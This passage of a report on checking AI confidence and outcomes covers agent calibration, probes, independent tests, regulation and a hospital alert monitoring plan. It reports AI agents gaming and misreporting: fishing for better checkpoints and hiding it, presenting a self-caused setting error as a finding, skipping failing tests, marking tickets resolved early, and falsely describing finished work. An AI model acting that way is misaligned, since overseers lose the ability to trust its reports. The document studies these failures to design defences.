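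Taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overconfidence. Recalibration can correct overconfidence but not ranking, so an operator with enough labelled tasks to recalibrate might reasonably prefer this combination if its AUROC advantage holds up in a larger test.

Agreement between models was a poor safeguard. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Using a reviewer from a different company did not reliably help either. In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average chance of success of 74 percent for its own patches and 51 percent for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72 percent for its own and 91 percent for GPT's.

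### Models released since mid-2026

The models in this experiment are now several versions old, and newer ones succeed at many more tasks. There are signs that newer models also describe themselves more accurately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model is about a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate its own capabilities, with the error rate on an internal benchmark falling from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the benchmark doesn't compare claims of finished work with verified results.

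Reports on longer research tasks are less reassuring. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Adjusted for speed, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human invention's gain, and Fable's achieved none.

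Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their working notes showed that they recognised the effect of doing this. Fable wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its true average. A reader who sees only the best score can't distinguish this gain from a real improvement.

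Older agents already tended to overrate weak ideas. In *ResearchGym*, a test by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), agents had to improve on the existing methods in five research projects. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, although that run beat the human researchers' solution. The paper lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the recurring failures, alongside impatience and poor use of time.

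Epoch AI has also tested newer models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who didn't check the settings would see nothing wrong in its report.

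Epoch AI held the next round in November. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, not one of the six models did any task to the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These results don't establish whether the gap between predicted and actual success has narrowed, because none of them compares a model's estimates with its success rate on the same tasks. A model can also appear better calibrated because it succeeds more often, without getting any better at identifying which of its attempts failed. If a model estimates a 77 percent chance of success for every task, it is 55 points too confident when it succeeds 22 percent of the time, but only 7 points too confident when it succeeds 70 percent of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, which is no better than chance.

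### Training a model to state better estimates

*CALIBER* trains a language model to state its confidence on mathematics problems twice, once before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If six of eight attempts are right, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 in all eight, because nothing distinguishes the attempts before the reasoning starts. The target for the second estimate is 1 in the six right attempts and 0 in the two wrong ones.

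The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target, as in the Brier score, so exaggerating confidence raises the average penalty. If a model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, always stating 1 gives an average penalty of 0.25 in this example, while always stating 0.75 gives 0.1875. Training also has to reward right answers. Otherwise the model could avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

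With a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, *CALIBER* had an ECE 52.5 percent lower than the best method that trains a single estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it again had the lowest ECE, but its Brier score and AUROC were only close to the best.

*CALIBER* had the best ECE and Brier score of the compared methods on the unfamiliar science and trivia questions, and was competitive but not the best on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Giving each estimate its own target reduced ECE on all the unfamiliar sets. All these questions have one checkable answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that spend hours changing files.

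### Predicting success from internal activity

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether a model's internal activity predicts success better than its visible output. Their main probe works in four steps:

1. Record the activity of the network's last layer at the end of each action, such as a shell command, leaving out the final submission.
2. Average these recordings over the whole task and compress the result to 64 numbers.
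3. Use logistic regression to predict success from the 64 numbers, based on tasks with known outcomes.
4. Turn the prediction into a probability with Platt scaling.

The table gives the range of AUROC across three small, older open models. The middle column shows results for a method that looks for patterns in token probabilities over the course of a task.

| Kind of task | Calibrated token probabilities | Patterns over the task | Internal probe |
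|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 0.48–0.63 | 0.58–0.74 | 0.65–0.81 |
| Database queries | 0.45–0.70 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Python programs | 0.51–0.56 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.71–0.78 |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the probe had a higher AUROC than either method based on visible output. In the ninth, the highest AUROC came from a second internal method, which measures how much the activity changes from step to step.

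For one model's Python programs, the token probabilities had a lower ECE after calibration than the probe (0.002 against 0.040). But their AUROC was 0.520, against 0.784 for the probe, so they were little more useful than stating the model's 36 percent success rate every time.

These scores come from probes that Mammen and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task. They don't show that a probe trained on database queries would work on shell commands, or that it would still work after a model update. Before relying on a probe, an organisation should test it on a kind of task it wasn't trained on. Customers of closed models usually can't use probes, because providers don't give them access to the models' internal activity.

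### Tests that the agent did not write

Since no estimate is reliable enough to replace checking, an operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For software, the best evidence is a set of tests that somebody else wrote before the work began, stored where the agent can't read or change them. An agent's own tests tend to repeat its misunderstandings. If the agent wrongly assumes that prices should include tax, both its program and its test will include tax, and the test will pass.

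Agents can also satisfy a visible test without doing the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects users' complaints from Reddit. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Another judged an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed.

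For research tasks, the equivalent is to rerun the evaluation from the original files. The operator should require a log of every run, including discarded ones, and repeat the winning method several times with new random starting values. Averaging the new runs removes the advantage of picking the best of ten. Garikaparthi and colleagues also use a separate program to search each agent's logs and file changes for tampering with the scoring. They tested this program by planting known forms of cheating.

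### A reviewer told to look for faults

In the next check, a person or a second agent reviews the work, with instructions to find faults rather than confirm that it is correct. The reviewer should get the original request and the finished work but not the agent's summary, which could make a weak result look plausible.

Automated reviewers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors they find in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30 percent. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 99 percent in July. The bug-finding results from February are therefore probably a poor guide to today's reviewers.

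The 99 percent figure comes from a set of papers with one error each, and it doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer that objects to everything would find 100 percent of errors. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are good, and a reviewer objects to 19 of the 20 bad ones and 24 of the good ones. Only 19 of its 43 objections are right. The operator should therefore ask the reviewer to report each fault in a form someone can reproduce, such as an input that makes the program fail. Reproduced faults can become permanent tests.

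### A record of claimed and verified success

User complaints are a poor substitute for a record of outcomes. In 10.3 percent of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified in Reddit posts, an agent gave a false account of what it had done. One agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. The 10.3 percent figure isn't the rate of false reports, since people choose what to post about. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, only about half described a specific failure when asked to recall one, and they rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice.

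The record should have a line for every task, including those the agent gave up on. Each line needs the model's version, the kind of task, the confidence estimates made before and after the work, and what the agent reported. The operator then verifies a random sample and adds the results. Recording the estimates before anyone knows the outcome prevents later corrections from making them look better.

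With enough verified tasks, the operator can recalibrate the agent's stated confidence. Suppose the agent states one of three levels of confidence, and the operator has verified 200 tasks.

| Stated confidence | Verified tasks | Succeeded | Observed success | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 31% |
| 85% | 100 | 38 | 38% | 37% |
| 95% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 46% |

The scaling also covers confidence levels that have not appeared yet. For example, a stated 90 percent would become 40 percent. The AUROC in this example is only 0.56, so sorting tasks by confidence would do little to help reviewers find the failures. Even the agent's most confident reports in this record are wrong more often than right, so the operator should check every report before accepting it.

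This recalibration, like any other, may be wrong once conditions change. If the provider releases a better version, the old scaling will understate its success, and reviewers will check its work more than they need to. Overstating success is more dangerous. This can happen when an operator who has recorded good results on small repairs applies the same correction after the agent starts rebuilding whole systems, where it fails more often. Each new version and each new kind of task therefore needs its own verified sample, and until that exists the operator should treat the agent's stated confidence as untested.

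## Who has to check and what happens when a check fails

Verifying outcomes takes skilled staff, access to records and a willingness to hear bad news. Four parties could do it, but each usually lacks at least one of these.

| Who | Access | Competence | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and its logs, but often not the outcomes | Knows the system best | Loses sales if the result is bad |
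| Institution that uses the system | Its own cases and outcomes, but often not the model | Knows the work, but may have no statistician | Suffers from failures, but has a purchase to defend |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Some specialists for many products | Has nothing to sell, but may have approved the system |
| Outside evaluator | Only what the others provide | Often high | Depends on who pays and who can block publication |

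The institution that uses the system should do the routine measuring, because it has the outcome data and a failure may affect only its own site. Hospitals, for example, measured how the first Epic sepsis model performed on their patients. A small clinic may have too few cases, but it can pool its outcome data with others that use the same product. Buyers can use the contract to get some of the access they lack, such as a log of every score and advance notice of any change to the model. The contract should also let them publish their results.

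### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explicitly require calibration, so a developer could declare a high AUROC without checking calibration. Better measurement methods may come later, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

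Article 72 covers systems in use. Standard Intelligence's *post market monitoring*, a compliance guide, summarises it as a duty to collect and analyse relevant data from users or other sources throughout a system's lifetime. The duty goes beyond writing a plan, but the article doesn't set the number of labelled cases or the fall in accuracy that must lead to action. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

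No developer has to meet these high-risk duties yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be reduced. Medical devices already have their own EU rules on surveillance after sale.

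Older systems get a wider exemption. If a developer has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A system can fail silently without any change in its design, so such a failure doesn't end the exemption. The exemption also gives developers a reason to delay redesigns that would improve old systems.

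Once the duties apply, institutions that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them according to the instructions. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities.

### US rules for medical devices and weapons

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale. Dolin and colleagues note that its guidelines for medical software emphasise statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. But these guidelines are recommendations, and in September 2025 the agency was still asking for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

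Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. A silent failure can go unreported, because a doctor who discovers a tumour late may have no reason to suspect the software that missed it. The FDA can require monitoring of a particular device, but it doesn't require every developer to measure calibration or accuracy in the field. Some decision-support software isn't legally a device.

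The FDA also has a procedure for planned updates. Under a 2022 law, a developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model and how the developer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify users if the device doesn't work as intended. A developer who never updates a model doesn't need a plan, even if the patients change a lot.

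US military rules put more weight on testing before use. By law, a major weapons programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing, in which typical users try the system under realistic combat conditions. The law also restricts the contractor's staff from helping to run those trials, which addresses the conflict of interest in the Army's scoring of Patriot. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and further testing after changes to the system, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require calibration. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

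| Rules | Calibration | Accuracy before use | Accuracy during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Not required by name | An "appropriate" level, declared by the developer | A monitoring plan and collection of performance data |
| FDA, medical devices | No general requirement | Evidence varies with the device | Recommended, and required for some devices |
| US military, weapons | Not required by name | Realistic operational tests | New tests after changes to the system |

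An institution can therefore comply with all the rules that apply to it and still not know whether its system's confidence is right.

### Enforcement over accuracy claims

Authorities can also act against a developer that advertises false accuracy figures. The clearest case is Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. Workado had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, and posted it online with their test results.

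Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5 percent and the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Anyone who compared the advertisement with the published results could have found the discrepancy.

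In its April 2025 announcement, the Federal Trade Commission called the 53 percent an "accuracy rate" and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Both descriptions are true only for AI-written text. If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must have been right about 96 percent of the human-written ones. Of 1,000 texts, it would flag 266 AI-written and 21 human-written ones, so 93 percent of its flags would be correct. But about a third of the texts it cleared (234 of 713) would be AI-written, so a customer would have much more reason to doubt a clean result than a flag.

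The Commission made its order final in August 2025. Workado can't make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and that Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The order generally lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. It doesn't require Workado to keep measuring accuracy if it stops making claims.

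The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is harder to judge because there is no tested figure to compare with the claim. At least four large Texas hospitals used the company's software, which drafts clinical summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe" rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. In 2024 the attorney general's office said its investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the office had misrepresented the agreement. The company paid no penalty but agreed to disclose more about how it measures performance and how its products could cause harm.

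Verifying such a low rate takes a lot of work. If the rate is per summary, an evaluator would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. A hospital that is given such a figure should ask how many summaries people checked and what they counted as an error.

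Both cases concerned what a company told its customers. A developer may face no such action when its system's performance falls if its claim was true when made and it has since stopped advertising. The institution using the system still needs its own plan for that decline.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

Switching off a system is safe only if the system wasn't helping. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model called COMPOSER at the University of California, San Diego. After its introduction, the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, which the researchers equated to 22 more survivors in about five months. The study only compared periods before and after the launch, but if the model caused the drop, switching it off for a month because of a false alarm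 would lead to four or five more deaths.

At two Duke University hospitals, by contrast, a simpler early-warning score produced 175,357 alerts in a year. Nurses ignored 86 percent of the alerts, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. The evaluation found no significant effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Switching off the alerts would probably have done patients little harm and spared the nurses many interruptions.

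A simple comparison can help a hospital decide whether to suspend a system while it investigates an alarm. Let p be the chance that the system has really failed, H the weekly harm from using a failed system, and B the weekly benefit of a working one. Suspending it is better if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, equivalently, if p is greater than B / (B + H).

A single alarm is often weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Suppose a system has failed in 20 of 1,000 monthly tests, and the test catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. There will be 18 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 percent of alarms will be real. If the hospital repeats the test on new cases after each alarm, about 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones will remain, and the share that are real will rise to 87 percent.

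If a working alert does four times as much good in a week as a failed one does harm, the hospital should suspend it only when the probability that it has failed exceeds 80 percent, which means waiting for the second test. For a weapon that might shoot down friendly aircraft, the harm from a failed system could be 20 times the benefit of a working one. The threshold is then about 5 percent, so the operator should stop automatic firing at the first alarm.

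### Matching the response to the fault

An institution should agree on how it will respond to a failed check before it starts using a system. After a failure, the people who chose the system may be tempted to explain the failure away, and others may want to abandon a system that needs only a small repair.

| What the check finds | Response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking but wrong probabilities | Recalibrate on recent labelled cases | Doesn't improve the ranking |
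| More false alarms than staff can answer | Raise the threshold | Misses more cases |
| Errors concentrated in one ward, group or kind of input | Restrict use to the other cases | The excluded cases need another procedure |
| Poor ranking, or a serious failure that nobody can explain | Return to the earlier procedure | Loses whatever benefit remained |
| Repairs fail, or the system does more harm than good at every threshold | Withdraw it | Staff need a permanent replacement |

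Notification belongs with every response, because people who know about a fault can allow for it while others repair it.

Dolin and colleagues suggest looking for the affected subgroup as soon as a test confirms a fall in performance, then collecting labels from that subgroup for recalibration. They consider finding the subgroup an unsolved problem. A hospital can at least start with the divisions it already records, such as ward, age and type of scanner.

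Recalibration and the alert threshold need to be decided together. Suppose an alert sounds when a patient's stated risk reaches 20 percent, and the hospital finds that patients with that score have a true risk of 10 percent. If it corrects every patient's odds by the same factor, a score of 36 percent becomes 20 percent. Leaving the threshold at 20 percent would then silence the alert for everyone who used to score between 20 and 36 percent.

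An increase in alerts doesn't by itself show what is wrong. Amusa and colleagues list a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent and the hospital temporarily turned off the model. The increase could have come from a failing model, more seriously ill patients, or both. In any of these cases, staff may have been too busy to answer the alerts.

### A plan for one hospital alert

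Suppose a hospital admits 500 patients a week and uses a model to warn nurses that a patient may need emergency treatment within a day. In the shadow trial, the model flagged 50 patients a week, and 15 of them needed emergency treatment that nobody had yet ordered. It missed another 10 such patients. A response team can visit up to 60 flagged patients a week.

The hospital decides that finding one of these patients is worth ten needless visits. The alert's weekly net benefit is therefore 15 − 35/10, or 11.5, measured in patients found. It stays positive as long as more than one in eleven alerts is correct.

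Two clinicians review each sampled record without seeing the model's score. They judge whether the patient needed emergency treatment, not whether an emergency happened, so an alert that led to successful early treatment still counts as correct. The hospital sets these triggers before launch:

| Check | Normal result | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged each week | 50 | 65 or more | About 2% |
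| Correct alerts among 100 random flagged patients, every four weeks | 30 | 20 or fewer | About 2% |
| Missed patients who needed emergency treatment, every four weeks | 40 | 55 or more | About 1% |

Together, these checks will produce one or two false alarms a year. Most will come from the weekly count, which also takes the least work to investigate. If the share of correct alerts halves to 15 percent, the second check has a 93 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first four-week sample.

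When a trigger is reached, the hospital follows these steps:

1. **Same day.** An analyst looks for missing data, changed units and recent software updates. Nurses learn that the alert is under review and that they shouldn't treat its silence as reassurance. The alert stays on.
2. **Within a week.** The clinicians review another 100 flagged patients. At ten minutes per record for each of them, this takes about 33 hours of work. If more than 40 of the 200 alerts reviewed so far were correct, the hospital keeps the alert as it is, unless another trigger still needs a response. If 19 to 40 were correct, it repairs the alert while using it. If 18 or fewer were correct, the net benefit is negative, and the hospital returns to its earlier procedure that day.
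3. **After a repair.** The model runs unseen alongside the current alert, or alongside the earlier procedure if the alert is off. It returns to normal use if at least 25 of 100 new flagged patients needed emergency treatment. A model restored to 30 percent will pass about 89 percent of the time, and one still at 15 percent will pass less than 1 percent of the time.
4. **After two failed repairs.** The hospital withdraws the model.

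If the third check sets off the alarm, the clinicians also look at which patients the model missed. Its alerts may still be useful, so the hospital might keep them on while nurses observe the affected group more often.

Suppose an update to the records system makes the model flag 80 patients a week, only 15 of them correctly. Clinicians who check 200 alerts find about 38 correct. If the hospital changes nothing, the team can visit only 60 of the 80 patients. A random 60 would include about 11 of the 15 correct alerts, for a net benefit of about 6.4. If a higher threshold cuts the alerts to 50, with 12 correct and 38 false, the net benefit is 12 − 38/10, or 8.2. Switching the alert off would reduce the net benefit to zero. The hospital should raise the threshold while the software team corrects the data.

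The earlier procedure might be a score that nurses work out by hand every four hours. They should practise it twice a year, because staff who have relied on an automatic alert may have forgotten it and new staff may never have learned it. The hospital also needs to know how many patients this procedure finds. The Duke alerts were based on a standard score of this kind, so an older method isn't necessarily a good one.

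A senior doctor on duty, who had no part in buying the model, should have the authority to switch it off at any hour. Once a failure is confirmed, the hospital should tell ward staff during the same shift and send the developer examples within two days, so that the developer can warn other hospitals. If a patient has died or been seriously injured, the hospital should also check its legal duties. US hospitals, for instance, must report to the FDA within ten working days any death that a medical device may have caused.

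Finally, the hospital reviews the patients whom the model cleared after the last check it passed. This review mostly reveals harm that has already happened if the model gives alerts about the next 24 hours, but it could find people who still have time to be treated if the model reads cancer scans.
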